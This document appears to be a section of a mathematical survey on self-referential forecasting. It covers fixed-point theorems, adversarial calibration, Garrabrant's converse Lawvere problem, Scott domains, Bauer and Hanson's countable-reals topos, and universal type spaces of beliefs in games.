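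An announced forecast can remain true after the agent reacts to it if the forecast is a probability and the reaction is gradual. Let p be the announced probability that the agent will act, and let r(p) be the probability that it acts after hearing p. The forecast is true if r(p) = p, which makes p a fixed point of r. Suppose that r(p) = 0.9 − 0.6p. This agent is less likely to act when the announced probability is higher, acting with probability 0.9 if told 0 and 0.3 if told 1. Solving p = 0.9 − 0.6p gives p = 0.5625, so an agent told 0.5625 acts with that probability.

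If an agent acts exactly when p, the forecast probability that it will act, is below 1/2, then every forecast misses the actual probability by at least 1/2. For example, the agent certainly acts if told 0.4 and certainly doesn't if told 0.5 or 0.6.

The second agent has no true forecast because its response jumps. The difference r(p) − p cannot be negative at p = 0 or positive at p = 1, so if r is continuous, the difference is zero at some p from 0 to 1, and that p is a true forecast. Brouwer's theorem extends this to any finite number of dimensions. It states that every continuous function from a non-empty, closed, bounded and convex set to itself has a fixed point. A set is convex if it contains the straight line between any two of its points. The possible probabilities for several actions form such a set, so an agent with many actions also has a true forecast if it responds continuously.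 The theorem does not cover compass headings, because they form a circle, which is not convex.

In 1941 Shizuo Kakutani extended the theorem to cases where each forecast permits a set of responses. Let R(p) be the set of probabilities with which the agent might act after hearing p. Kakutani's theorem requires each R(p) to be non-empty and convex. It also requires that if some forecasts approach p, and permitted responses to them approach q, then q is a permitted response to p. Then some p belongs to R(p). The jumping agent fits the theorem if we let it act with any probability when told exactly 1/2. R(1/2) is then the whole interval from 0 to 1, which contains 1/2, and the forecast 1/2 is true if the agent tosses a fair coin to decide. If the agent could only act or refrain with certainty, R(1/2) would contain only 0 and 1. That set is not convex, and again no forecast would be true. The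 reflective oracles described in a later section also randomise at exact ties.

A true forecast can exist and still be hard to reach by trial and error. Suppose a forecaster announces 0.9 to the first agent, observes how often it acts, and announces that frequency next. The forecasts are 0.9, 0.36, 0.684, 0.4896 and so on, and their distance from the true forecast, 0.5625, is multiplied by 0.6 each time. If the agent instead acts with probability 1 − p when the forecast is p, the true forecast is 1/2, but the same procedure alternates between 0.9 and 0.1 forever.

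Even a forecaster that knows r may do better by announcing a different number. Forecasters are often rewarded under a proper scoring rule, which makes the honest forecast the best one when it has no influence on the event. As the title of *Proper scoring rules don't guarantee predicting fixed points* indicates, this guarantee can fail when the forecast does influence the event. Under squared error, a standard proper scoring rule, the first agent's forecaster has an expected penalty of 0.9 − 2.4p + 2.2p². The penalty is smallest at p = 6/11, or about 0.545, where the agent acts with probability 0.573. The forecaster accepts this small inaccuracy because the lower forecast makes the agent slightly more predictable.

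Social scientists took up the question because people read forecasts about themselves. In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, writing about social events such as prices, and Herbert Simon, writing about election polls, argued that a correct public forecast exists if the outcome varies continuously with the forecast. Scriven objects that votes may well jump at 50%, where the forecast winner changes. Suppose 55% of voters favour a candidate, but supporters worth 10 points desert her if a poll forecasts that she will win. A forecast above 50% then produces 45%, and any other forecast produces 55%, so no forecast is true. If supporters worth only 3 points desert, a forecast of 52% is true. Scriven also notes that Simon's pollster has to know what the vote would be without a forecast and how each forecast would change it. A single rich voter who bought the same information could upset the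 result.

### Calibration against an adversary

A forecast of a 70% chance of rain is consistent with both rain and dry weather, so only a long record can refute it. Dawid, in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982), calls a forecaster well calibrated if, for instance, events given a 30% probability occur 30% of the time in the long run.

Oakes (1985), in *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist*, showed that no forecasting rule of the kind Dawid had considered is calibrated for every possible sequence of outcomes, and Dawid reached a similar conclusion the same year. Foster and Hart (2021), in *Forecast-Hedging and Calibration*, give a counterexample for deterministic forecasters, in which it rains exactly on the days when the forecast is below 50%. The frequency of rain on those days is 100%, so the error is more than 1/2. On all other days the frequency is zero, so the error is at least 1/2.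 This is Putnam's construction with rain in place of the left button. For example, each time Laplace's rule forecasts exactly 1/2 for left, the agent presses right.

Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra showed in 1998 that a forecaster can guarantee calibration by randomising. Each day the forecaster draws the forecast from a chosen distribution, and the adversary who controls the weather may know the distribution but not the draw. Foster and Hart explain the result by "forecast hedging", choosing forecasts so that today's error tends to offset past errors.

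Suppose a forecaster uses multiples of 10%. It has forecast 50% on twenty days, of which 14 were rainy, 4 more than the expected 10. It has also forecast 60% on twenty days, of which 8 were rainy, 4 fewer than the expected 12. The two errors total 8. Today it hedges by tossing a fair coin to choose between 50% and 60%.

| | forecast 50% | forecast 60% | average total error |
|---|---|---|---|
| rain | 8.5 | 7.6 | 8.05 |
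| dry | 7.5 | 8.6 | 8.05 |

The average rises by 0.05, half the gap between neighbouring forecasts, whatever the weather. A finer scale makes the rise smaller. The forecaster can always find two suitable neighbours. It cannot rain less often than a 0% forecast predicts or more often than a 100% forecast predicts, so somewhere on the scale the record changes from surplus (or no error) to deficit (or no error). A full proof also has to handle errors close to zero, where one day's weather can turn a surplus into a deficit.

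The guarantee fails if the adversary sees the result of the coin flip. It can then make it rain whenever the coin selects 50% and keep it dry whenever the coin selects 60%, so the total error grows every time. An agent that reads its own forecast before acting is in the same position as this adversary.

Foster and Hart recover a guarantee for deterministic forecasters by smoothing the test. The classic test counts days with a forecast of 69.9% separately from days with a forecast of 70%. Their continuous calibration counts them almost entirely together, and gives less weight to forecasts further apart. Let s(x) be the surplus of rain over forecast on past days, weighted towards days with forecasts near x, so that s varies continuously with x. If s(0) is zero or negative, the forecaster announces 0%, since today's weather then can't lower the surplus. If s(1) is zero or positive, it announces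 100%. Otherwise s is positive at 0 and negative at 1, so it is zero at some forecast in between. The forecaster announces that forecast, so today's error doesn't add to an existing surplus or deficit. With more than two kinds of weather, Brouwer's theorem guarantees that a suitable forecast exists.

Since the forecaster is deterministic, the adversary gains nothing from hearing the forecast early. Suppose it rains exactly when the forecast is below 50%, and the forecaster alternates between 49.9% and 50.1%. The forecaster fails the classic test because it rains on every 49.9% day and never on a 50.1% day, but it passes the smoothed test because it rains on about half the days with a forecast near 50%.

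A forecaster can pass this test with little knowledge of what will happen. Laplace's rule passes it against Putnam's agent because the rule's forecasts approach 1/2 and the agent presses left half the time, but the forecasts never reflect the fact that the presses alternate. Foster and Hart themselves call "forecasting" a misnomer here, because the procedure corrects the past record and does not predict what will happen next.

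The smoothed guarantee is still useful to people who respond gradually to forecasts, for instance because they hardly care which action they take near the threshold. In games, if players repeatedly make their best replies to forecasts that pass the classic test, their average play approaches a correlated equilibrium, in which each player does best by following private advice from a shared random source. Foster and Hart prove that if the forecasts are deterministic and pass the smoothed test, then in most periods the players are approximately at a Nash equilibrium, in which each player's policy is a best reply to the others'.

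### Whether to forecast one's own choice

The philosophers Wolfgang Spohn and Isaac Levi argue that an agent cannot sensibly assign a probability to one of its own options while deliberating about it, a thesis Levi calls "deliberation crowds out prediction". If they are right, the program that forecasts its own press and then does the opposite already goes wrong when it makes the forecast.

Rabinowicz (2002), in *Does practical deliberation crowd out self-prediction?*, examines two arguments for the thesis, one of them about betting. Suppose that probabilities are betting rates, so that an agent who gives left a probability of 0.7 will pay up to 7 for a bet that returns 10 if it presses left. Suppose also that the agent values pressing left at 5 and pressing right at 8. If it buys the bet and presses left, it gets 5 + 10 minus the price, which is more than 8 as long as the price is below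 7. The agent will therefore pay up to 7, which suggests a probability of 0.7. But if the bet returns 100, the agent will pay up to 97, which suggests a probability of 0.97. The rate depends on the size of the bet and on how much the agent values each option, so it does not measure how likely the agent thinks it is to press left.

The other argument is that such probabilities would be useless. The agent has to compare 5 with 8, which doesn't involve the probability that it will press left.

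Rabinowicz disputes the case for the thesis, and Levi defends the thesis in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*. Hájek (2016), in *Deliberation welcomes prediction*, rejects the betting argument and several others, and proposes theoretical uses for an agent's probabilities about its own options. The betting example seems to show only that a bet can change which option is best, which is less than Spohn and Levi want. The agent could still have probabilities for its options, just as water still has a temperature when the thermometer heats it. Vavova (2016), in *Deliberation and Prediction*, agrees that Hájek exposes the faults of some arguments, but thinks he overlooks the most plausible version of the thesis and the best argument for it.

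James Joyce also rejects the thesis. Liu and Price argue in *Ramsey and Joyce on deliberation and prediction* that much of his disagreement with its defenders is about words. If probabilities are betting rates, as in Frank Ramsey's account, the thesis holds, but Liu and Price show that it fails under a trivial extension of that account. They trace Joyce's rejection to how he uses "intention", "prediction" and "belief". As an agent makes up its mind to press left, something in it shifts towards left, and this can be called either a growing intention or a rising probability.

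The argument from uselessness is harder to dismiss as merely verbal, but it assumes that the agent learns nothing about anything else from its own choice. The embedded agents of Meulemans and colleagues treat their own actions as evidence of how similar agents will act, so their self-forecasts affect what they expect from others. An agent that declines to forecast itself can also still make other people's forecasts of it wrong. Askell (2019), in *Does deliberation limit prediction?*, considers the claim that one cannot always predict a free agent, even with full information about the agent and its situation, and even if it does not choose at random. Scriven's chooser would be an example if she could always finish her calculation, but Lewis and Richardson reject that premise. An agent that is given the forecast of its action before it acts does not need the premise, because it does not have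 to calculate the forecast itself.

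## Spaces of agents that map onto their own policies

Brouwer's theorem guarantees at least one true forecast for an agent that responds continuously, but it doesn't show that there is a space of agents that can carry out every continuous policy towards its own members. In March 2017 Scott Garrabrant asked whether such a space exists. He later named this question the converse Lawvere problem in *The Ubiquitous Converse Lawvere Problem* (2017).

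### Garrabrant's question

Suppose that each agent observes one agent, possibly itself, and then presses left with some probability and right otherwise. Let X be the space of agents, and let E(a, x) be the probability that agent a presses left when it observes agent x. X must be a topological space, which is a set with enough structure to say which functions on it are continuous. Garrabrant wants E to be continuous in a and x together, and he wants every continuous function from X to [0, 1] to be some agent's policy. He is therefore asking for a continuous surjection (a map that reaches every policy) from X to [0, 1]^X, the space of these functions.

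Because the map from agents to policies is surjective, every continuous policy belongs to some agent. Garrabrant gives two reasons for requiring this map to be continuous. First, a small change in an agent should change its policy only slightly. Second, agents respond to each other's policies. In the three-agent table, for example, agent 3 observes an agent x and does what x would do on observing agent 1. Agent 3's policy therefore sends x to E(x, 1), which is continuous only if behaviour varies continuously with the agent.

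The dimmer switch example showed that neither counting nor the diagonal argument rules out such a space. If X existed, applying Lawvere's theorem to its table would prove the one-dimensional case of Brouwer's theorem, that every continuous map from [0, 1] to itself has a fixed point. The problem gets its name because Lawvere's theorem derives fixed points from a complete table, while Garrabrant asks whether [0, 1], which is known to have the fixed points, also has such a table.

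A positive answer would connect two groups of results that researchers in agent foundations use separately. Cantor's, Gödel's and Kleene's theorems are proved by diagonal arguments, while proofs that games have Nash equilibria rely on Brouwer's or Kakutani's theorem. Proving Brouwer's theorem in n dimensions by a diagonal argument would require a space that maps onto the continuous functions from itself to an n-dimensional ball.

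### Why familiar spaces fail

Garrabrant's quick test for a proposed solution is to check whether it would work equally well for a circle. If it would, it must contain a mistake, because compass headings form a circle and no complete table exists for them.

The simplest candidate is X = [0, 1]. A continuous table on a square is uniformly continuous, so there is a single distance δ such that changing the observation by less than δ changes every agent's probability by less than 1/2. If δ is 0.01, a policy that rises from 0 at x = 0.5 to 1 at x = 0.505 is continuous but changes too fast to be any agent's row.

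If the agents fill the whole real line, those further from zero may react more sharply, so a single δ may not work for all of them. In this case a different policy is missing. The observations 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on approach 0. For each whole number i, the agents from −i to i form a closed and bounded set, so by continuity there is an N(i) such that each of these agents' probability of pressing left on observing 1/N(i) differs by less than 2^−i from its probability on observing 0. We can choose the N(i) so that N(1) < N(2) < N(3) and so on.

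A policy that equals 0 except for a narrow spike of height 2^−i at each observation 1/N(i) is continuous, because the spikes shrink towards zero. No agent between −i and i can carry it out, since the policy changes by exactly 2^−i between the observations 0 and 1/N(i), and the agent's probability changes by less. Every agent lies between −i and i for some i, so no agent carries out the policy. Like Yanofsky's off-diagonal example, this argument doesn't require any agent to observe itself.

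The argument extends to every manifold, which is a space, such as a plane or a sphere, that looks like Euclidean space near each point. It also covers countable unions of manifolds, including the fractions and the real line with the whole numbers removed, which one participant in the discussion had proposed as a solution. The argument requires a convergent sequence of observations and a division of the agents into countably many compact pieces. (In Euclidean space, a set is compact if it is closed and bounded.) If instead every point of X is isolated, all functions on X are continuous and Cantor's theorem applies directly.

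David Simmons, a mathematician who joined the discussion, argued that continuity was the wrong requirement because a continuous policy may become arbitrarily sensitive to small changes in what the agent observes. He preferred uniform continuity on bounded sets, which limits this sensitivity within any bounded region, and proved that no space with a measure of distance has a complete table of the policies that meet this requirement. If the points in each bounded region keep some minimum distance from one another, Cantor's theorem applies again. Otherwise, one can build a policy with ever smaller and steeper steps that eventually changes faster than each agent's policy.

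Another participant gave a practical reason to require uniform continuity everywhere. Suppose an agent must calculate its probability to a given precision with an amount of computation that doesn't depend on what it observes. It can then read only a limited number of digits of the observation, so its policy must be uniformly continuous. But the same participant defended Garrabrant's choice of plain continuity, because every computable function on the real numbers is continuous and some are not uniformly continuous. For example, a program can calculate sin(1/x) for any x above 0, but it needs more and more digits of x as x approaches 0.

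Garrabrant first asked for a homeomorphism between X and [0, 1]^X, a one-to-one matching that is continuous in both directions. Sam Eisenstat proved that none exists. With a homeomorphism, similar policies would belong to similar agents. Lawvere's proof turns each continuous map g from [0, 1] to itself into a policy, then into an agent a, and finally into the fixed point E(a, a). If each step were continuous, the proof would give similar maps similar fixed points.

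Fixed points can't always be chosen to vary continuously with the map. Suppose g maps the interval [0, 1] to itself by adding 0.001 to its input and capping the result at 1. Its only fixed point is 1. If g instead subtracts 0.001 and replaces any negative result with 0, its only fixed point is 0. The two maps never differ by more than 0.002, but their fixed points are at opposite ends of the interval. A smaller positive shift brings the maps closer together without moving the fixed points.

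Eisenstat's argument uses only the direction of the matching from policies to agents, so it also limits any solution to Garrabrant's actual question. Even if every continuous policy had an agent, no continuous procedure could turn a description of a policy into an agent that carries it out.

### Scott's domains

A space that mapped onto its own continuous self-maps would come close to a solution. Suppose that X maps continuously onto X^X, the space of continuous functions from X to itself. Suppose also that X contains a copy of [0, 1], and that some continuous map sends all of X to this copy without moving the copy's points. To find an agent for a policy, one could treat the policy as a function from X to the copy, find the agent that represents this function, and read its output as a probability.

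Spaces with the first property exist. In 1969 Dana Scott constructed one that is homeomorphic to its own space of continuous self-maps. He wanted a model of the lambda calculus, a formal language in which any expression can be applied to any other, including itself.

Higuchi works through a simpler example in which the points are sets of whole numbers. Each set serves both as data and as a list of instructions. An instruction has the form "output n once the input contains every member of u", where u is a finite set, and each instruction has its own code number. In Higuchi's coding, 14 means "always output 4" and 98 means "output 7 once the input contains 1 and 2". The set {14, 98} gives {4, 7} when applied to {1, 2}, but only {4} when applied to itself, because it contains neither 1 nor 2.

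A function on this space is continuous exactly when each output depends on a finite part of the input and more input never removes an output. Any such function f can be described by listing every instruction "output n once the input contains u" for which f(u) contains n. The table therefore includes every continuous function from the space to itself, although many sets can describe the same function.

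Let {0} stand for left, {1} for right and the empty set for no answer. The contrarian follows the instructions "output 1 once the input contains 0" and "output 0 once the input contains 1", which swap the buttons. They map the empty set to itself, so "no answer" is a fixed point, as it is for the universal machine. A function that outputs 0 when the input is empty and removes the 0 when more input arrives would not be continuous.

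Scott's domains cannot solve Garrabrant's problem because they lack the second property. Every continuous function from such a domain to [0, 1], with its usual topology, is constant. Suppose the function sends the empty set to p. In Scott's topology, the only open set that contains the empty set is the whole space, so continuity requires the function to send every point arbitrarily close to p, and therefore to p itself. An agent in this space that had to give an exact probability would give the same one whatever it observed.

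One can restore useful behaviour by letting agents output intervals that narrow as they receive more information. An agent whose rule is to act with probability 1 − p when the forecast is p then maps the interval [u, v] to [1 − v, 1 − u]. The probability 1/2 is a fixed point of this rule. But an agent with no information starts with [0, 1], and repeatedly applying the rule only gives [0, 1] again, so the agent avoids a contradiction but never arrives at a probability.

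### Matching pennies and FairBot

One objection to Garrabrant's question is that its continuity requirement rules out the best response in some games. In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails. The first player wins 1 if the coins match and loses 1 if they differ. Suppose the first player observes agents that show heads with a fixed probability p. The best response is heads if p is above 1/2 and tails if p is below 1/2. No agent in X can carry out this policy, because it is discontinuous at 1/2.

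A continuous policy can come close to the best response. For example, the first player can always show tails when p is at most 0.49, always show heads when p is at least 0.51, and increase the probability of heads linearly in between. The largest loss compared with the best response occurs at p = 0.495 and p = 0.505, where the player wins 0.005 on average instead of 0.01. A steeper line makes the loss smaller. The objection therefore matters most to theories that require exact best responses.

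Continuity does help in games between agents that read each other's code. Garrabrant considers a prisoner's dilemma in which E(a, b) is the probability that a cooperates with b, and a receives 2E(b, a) − E(a, b). Each agent gains more from the other's cooperation than it loses by cooperating, but if the other's policy stays fixed, it always does better by cooperating less. He wants a FairBot, an agent that cooperates with each agent exactly as often as that agent cooperates with it. FairBot's row in the table must therefore equal its column.

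Agent 3 in the original three-agent table has this property, because its row (left, right, left) matches the buttons the three agents press on observing agent 3. But a complete table need not contain such an agent. For any fixed agent a, the probability that x cooperates with a varies continuously with x, so some agent a′ cooperates with each x as often as x cooperates with a. Completeness alone doesn't ensure that a′ and a can be the same agent.

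Garrabrant therefore proposes a stronger condition. A continuous map f from X to Y is ubiquitous if, for every continuous map g from X to Y, f(x) = g(x) for some x. He asks for a space X with a ubiquitous map from X to [0, 1]^X. Such a map must be surjective, because for any policy, g could be the constant map that sends every agent to that policy, and f must agree with g somewhere.

Let f(x) be x's row and g(x) its column. Both vary continuously with x, so by ubiquity there is an agent whose row equals its column. This agent is FairBot. Ubiquity also implies a version of Kleene's recursion theorem for this space. Suppose a continuous procedure edits every agent, and now let g(x) be the policy of the edited version of x. Then some agent has the same policy before and after editing.

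The same method produces an UnfairBot, which cooperates with probability 1 − p when the other agent cooperates with probability p. If agents could only cooperate or defect with certainty, FairBot and UnfairBot could not both exist, because when they met, they would have to act the same to satisfy FairBot's rule and differently to satisfy UnfairBot's. With probabilities, each cooperates half the time and receives 2 × 1/2 − 1/2 = 1/2 on average. But when FairBot meets a copy of itself, the fairness condition only requires its probability of cooperating to equal itself, so any probability is possible.

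### McCallum's claimed answer

In the preprint *Brouwer Fixed Point Theorem as a Corollary of Lawvere*, McCallum (2020) claims to answer Garrabrant's original question in the negative by proving from the standard axioms of set theory that no space X has a continuous surjection to [0, 1]^X.

McCallum assumes that such a space exists and tries to derive a contradiction inside a smaller mathematical universe, which contains only some of the real numbers. This universe satisfies a weak set of axioms called RCA0, which guarantee, roughly, that anything computable from objects in the universe is also in it. Lawvere's proof is constructive, so a suitable version of the surjection would give every continuous map from [0, 1] to itself a fixed point within the universe. McCallum then uses a construction from Stephen Simpson's textbook on weak axiom systems that is supposed to supply a continuous map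 with no fixed point there.

This last step appears to fail, because the axioms of RCA0 are strong enough to prove the intermediate value theorem. Let g be a continuous map from [0, 1] to itself in the smaller universe. The difference g(p) − p is not negative at p = 0 and not positive at p = 1. We can repeatedly halve the interval, each time keeping a half across which the sign changes. If the difference is zero at some midpoint, that midpoint is a fixed point, and the universe contains it because it is a fraction. If the difference is never zero at a midpoint, its sign can always be determined from a close enough approximation, so the halving procedure computes a fixed point from g. The universe contains a fixed point either way, although no single program can decide which case applies.

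In two dimensions, however, some continuous map of a square moves every point by a positive distance in a universe where all functions are computable. This follows from a result by Orevkov that Bauer and Hanson (2026) cite in *The Countable Reals*. McCallum may have applied a construction for the square to the interval. A repaired proof for the square would apply to agents that output two probabilities, so answering Garrabrant's question would take a further step.

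McCallum also claims a positive result for a weaker version of the problem, in which the same agents have two notions of nearness, one for agents as they act and one for agents as others observe them. The notion for acting agents is finer, so it makes more functions continuous. The agents are uncountably long strings of zeros and ones, and there are more of them than there are real numbers, which McCallum concedes is perhaps too many for practical use.

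Using two notions of nearness could make the problem trivial. If no two acting agents count as near each other, any assignment of policies to agents is continuous. When the agents are the points of [0, 1], a surjection exists because there are at least as many agents as policies. McCallum therefore adds a condition ensuring that E(x, x), the agent's response to itself, also varies continuously under the coarser notion. Lawvere's proof then works, and McCallum derives Brouwer's theorem from it.

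But this construction seems to fail Garrabrant's test. McCallum applies the construction to a class of compact spaces that have a sufficiently regular measure of distance and can shrink continuously to a point. The preprint states that the proof does not essentially use the shrinking condition. A circle meets all the other conditions, so the same proof would show that every continuous map from a circle to itself has a fixed point. But rotating the circle by 90 degrees leaves no point fixed, so some step of the proof must be wrong or use the shrinking condition.

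The latest available version of the preprint dates from May 2020, and no corrected or refereed version seems to have appeared. Higuchi's survey reports the negative result but does not give its proof. McCallum announced the preprint in a forum post, *Scott Garrabrant’s problem on recovering Brouwer as a corollary of Lawvere*, and the only substantive reply corrects a separate claim about computational complexity. The converse Lawvere problem should therefore be considered open for general topological spaces.

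### A universe with countably many real numbers

Bauer and Hanson find a complete table by working in a different mathematical universe. They start from a method Cantor used to show that no sequence contains every real number. Given a sequence of numbers from [0, 1], one chooses an interval that excludes the first number, then a smaller interval inside it that excludes the second, and so on. The intervals close in on a number that is not in the sequence.

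A program can carry out this method if it receives increasingly accurate approximations to each number. In Bauer and Hanson's version, it chooses the interval from 0 to 1/5 if it confirms that the first number is above 2/5, and the interval from 4/5 to 1 if it confirms that the number is below 3/5. Suppose the number is exactly 1/2 and the first approximation has a possible error of 0.1. If that approximation is 0.55, the program can confirm only that the number is above 2/5. If it is 0.45, the program can confirm only that the number is below 3/5. The number the program produces therefore depends on which approximations it receives, even if the sequence is the same.

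Joseph Miller proved that, for some sequences, every such method fails if its result must not depend on the approximations. We can number all programs that take approximations to a sequence and may output a real number from 0 to 1. There is a sequence μ such that, if program n outputs the same number for all accurate approximations to μ, then that number is μ(n). So μ contains every number that a program can compute from it in this way.

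A program can be written to read its own entry in the sequence and contradict it. If program k produces 1 − μ(k), then μ(k) must equal 1 − μ(k), so μ(k) is 1/2. If program k instead produces 0 when it confirms that μ(k) is above 1/2, and 1 when it confirms that μ(k) is below 1/2, μ(k) is again 1/2. Approximations of μ(k) never confirm either condition, so the program runs forever without producing a number, and Miller's theorem does not require μ(k) to match any output.

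Miller's proof finds μ as a fixed point.

1. For any sequence a and program n, let J(n, a) be the smallest closed interval that contains all the numbers program n could produce from approximations to a. If the program stops giving useful output, the interval includes every number that its output so far has not ruled out.
2. Let F(a) be the set of sequences b for which each entry b(n) lies in J(n, a). This set is never empty, and it contains every weighted average of two of its members, so it is convex.
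3. A version of Kakutani's theorem for infinite sequences gives a sequence μ that belongs to F(μ). Each μ(n) then lies in J(n, μ). If program n always produces the same number from μ, J(n, μ) contains only that number, so μ(n) equals it.

No program can compute μ. If one could, another program could ignore the approximations it received, use the first program to generate its own, and apply Cantor's interval method to them. It would always produce the same number, and this number would be missing from μ, which contradicts Miller's theorem.

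Bauer and Hanson use μ to build a topos, which is a mathematical universe with its own sets, functions and logic. An existence claim is true in this universe if a single program can supply an example whichever approximation to μ it is given. Every real number from 0 to 1 in the universe therefore appears in μ. The universe also contains μ itself, which is then a surjection from the whole numbers to this interval, so the universe's real numbers are countable.

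This also yields an evaluation table for agents numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on. For each agent n and observation k, one can write a program s(n, k) that runs program n to obtain a policy and returns that policy's probability for k. E(n, k) is then entry s(n, k) of μ. If program n computes a policy from μ, row n is that policy. Otherwise μ still fills the row with numbers, so the table has no blanks. Its rows include every function from the whole numbers to [0, 1] that is in the universe.

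A universe's real numbers can be countable from outside even if the universe contains no list of them. For example, there are only countably many computable real numbers, because there are only countably many programs. But a universe built from computable functions has no function that lists its own real numbers, so they are uncountable from inside. Bauer and Hanson's universe does contain such a list, so its real numbers are countable from inside.

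Their logic has to do without two standard principles. One is the law of excluded middle, by which every statement is either true or false. With this law, one could define a map that sends 0 to 1 and every other number to 0. This map would have no fixed point, and Lawvere's theorem rules out such maps here. The other principle is countable choice, which allows infinitely many choices at once, one for each whole number. With it, one could make the choices in Cantor's interval method in advance, which would make the real numbers uncountable again.

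Even without these two principles, the topos has no complete table of the policies that choose between two buttons with certainty, because Cantor's diagonal proof for sequences of zeros and ones uses neither principle. In ordinary mathematics, the proof extends to real numbers through their binary digits, but this step is not available in the topos, where one cannot assume that every real number has a binary expansion.

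For any two real numbers x and y, either x ≤ y or y ≤ x still holds, but it is not generally true that x and y are either equal or different. No function from the real numbers to the real numbers has a jump, though Bauer and Hanson leave open whether every such function is continuous. They also show that open intervals with a total length below any chosen positive number can cover the whole interval from 0 to 1, which is impossible in ordinary mathematics.

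Lawvere's theorem now implies Brouwer's, in any finite number of dimensions and for infinite sequences. This argument is not an independent proof of the ordinary Brouwer theorem, because Miller's construction of μ already relies on an extension of it. Eisenstat's computability version of Garrabrant's question, presented in *Reflective oracles as a solution to the converse Lawvere problem*, has the same circularity.

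Bauer and Hanson's result does not answer Garrabrant's question, because he asks about a topological space in ordinary mathematics. Their agents are whole numbers, which are isolated points, so in ordinary mathematics every function from them to [0, 1] is continuous and Cantor's theorem rules out a complete table. Their table is complete only because the universe leaves out functions that programs cannot compute from μ. The result also does not give Garrabrant the stability he wanted. No two different whole numbers are arbitrarily close, so any assignment of policies meets the requirement that similar agents have similar policies. The result does show that a forecaster with access to μ could evaluate every policy in a class that includes policies reacting to the forecaster, as long as the actions are probabilities.

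## Models that contain every belief about themselves

Game theorists ask a similar question about beliefs. Suppose Ann and Bob bet against each other on a coin that neither can see. Ann's best bet may depend on how she thinks the coin fell, what she thinks Bob thinks, what she thinks Bob thinks she thinks, and so on. In 1967 John Harsanyi found a compact way to encode this endless list, which Siniscalchi (2007) reviews in *Epistemic Game Theory*. He gave each player a type, which determines the player's joint belief about the state of nature (here, heads or tails) and the other player's type.

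For example, suppose Ann has one type, which is certain of heads and thinks Bob is equally likely to be of type b1 or b2. Type b1 is certain of heads, b2 is certain of tails, and both are certain of Ann's type. Ann then gives probability 1/2 to Bob being wrong about the coin, and she is certain that he is right about her opinion. But this model has no type for an Ann who suspects that Bob thinks heads and tails are equally likely. *Topology-Free Typology of Beliefs* (Heifetz and Samet, 1998) points out that any particular type space may leave out types that exist only in a larger one.

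Let S be the set of states of nature and T the set of types. A type space is complete if every belief about S × T, the set of pairs of a state and a type, belongs to some type in T. Whether such a space exists depends on what counts as a belief.

### Beliefs as sets of possible states

The simplest choice is to define a belief as the set of combinations the player considers possible, which can be any non-empty set. If Bob has three types, there are 2 × 3 = 6 combinations of coin and type, so Ann has 2^6 − 1 = 63 possible beliefs. We can give Ann 63 types, one for each. But Bob then faces 2 × 63 = 126 combinations, so he needs 2^126 − 1 types.

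The impossibility also holds for infinite sets of types. One player, say Ann, has no more types than the other. By Cantor's theorem, the sets of combinations that involve Bob's types outnumber Bob's types, so they also outnumber Ann's. Brandenburger and Keisler (2006) give this argument in *An Impossibility Theorem on Beliefs in Games* before proving a stronger result. They also note that either player alone can have every belief about the other, as Ann did with 63 types, and that the impossibility arises only when both must.

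### Building the hierarchy of probabilities

Mertens and Zamir (1985), in *Formulation of Bayesian analysis for games with incomplete information*, showed that a complete space exists if beliefs are probability measures and S is compact. Adam Brandenburger and Eddie Dekel extended the result in *Hierarchies of beliefs and common knowledge* (1993, reprinted in 2023) to any S that is a complete separable metric space, such as the real line. (Complete here means that the space has no missing limit points, and separable means that some countable set of points comes arbitrarily close to every point.)

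Write Δ(X) for the set of probability measures on X. The construction describes Ann's beliefs one level at a time.

1. Her first-order belief is a measure on S, so it belongs to Δ(S).
2. Her second-order belief covers the coin and Bob's first-order belief together, so it belongs to Δ(S × Δ(S)).
3. Her third-order belief also covers Bob's second-order belief, so it belongs to Δ(S × Δ(S) × Δ(S × Δ(S))), and so on.

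Suppose Ann's second-order belief is as follows.

| coin | Bob's probability of heads | Ann's probability |
|---|---|---|
| heads | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| heads | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| tails | 0.5 | 0.3 |

The two rows for heads add up to 0.7, so her first-order belief must give heads a probability of 0.7. If it gave 0.6, she would have two different probabilities for heads. A hierarchy is coherent if each level agrees in this way with the levels below it.

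Because Ann's hierarchy is coherent, one belief can replace the infinite list. Andrei Kolmogorov proved that, for suitable spaces, measures that agree at every finite level determine exactly one measure on the infinite sequences. Ann's hierarchy therefore gives a single measure on combinations of the coin and Bob's entire hierarchy.

This measure may still assign positive probability to incoherent hierarchies for Bob, which do not correspond to any single belief of his. So we discard every hierarchy that assigns positive probability to the other player being incoherent. We then discard those that assign positive probability to the other player having a discarded hierarchy, and repeat this step indefinitely. In the hierarchies that remain, each player is certain that the other is coherent, certain that the other is certain of this, and so on.

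Let T be the set of remaining hierarchies, called the universal type space, which is the same for both players. Each type in T gives a measure on S × T. Conversely, any measure on S × T determines a first-order belief, a second-order belief and so on, which together form a type in T. This correspondence is a homeomorphism between T and Δ(S × T). Eisenstat proved that no homeomorphism exists between a space of agents and its continuous policies.

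A counting argument does not rule out this space, for the same reason it does not rule out a table of continuous policies. On a separable metric space, the probabilities of countably many events determine the whole measure.

The diagonal argument fails for a different reason. Let E(t, x) be the probability that a player of type t assigns to the other player being type x. The contrarian row would have a 1 for every x with E(x, x) = 0, and a 0 elsewhere. Infinitely many types assign probability 0 to the other player being their own type, so the row has infinitely many 1s. Probabilities can't add up to more than 1, so the row is not a belief, and T does not need a type for it. The earlier premise that the class contains the contrarians of its members is therefore false for beliefs.

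Beliefs, like policies, can depend on observations. A player in a game with several moves needs a belief for each event it might observe, including events it considered impossible. *Complete Conditional Type Structures* (De Vito, 2023) uses a complete type space for these conditional beliefs. Each coherent hierarchy in it again corresponds to a unique system of conditional beliefs about the state of nature and the other player's hierarchy.

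### Dropping topology

Kolmogorov's theorem relies on a notion of nearness, which a list of possible states of nature need not have. Heifetz and Samet found that without such assumptions, some hierarchies are coherent, meaning each finite level agrees with the one below, but do not extend to any measure on the set of all coherent hierarchies. So no player in any type space can have these beliefs.

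Heifetz and Samet therefore collect only the hierarchies that belong to some player in some type space. Each hierarchy already has a measure from that type space, so they don't need to construct one. The resulting space is universal, which means that every type space maps into it in exactly one way that preserves the states of nature and the players' beliefs.

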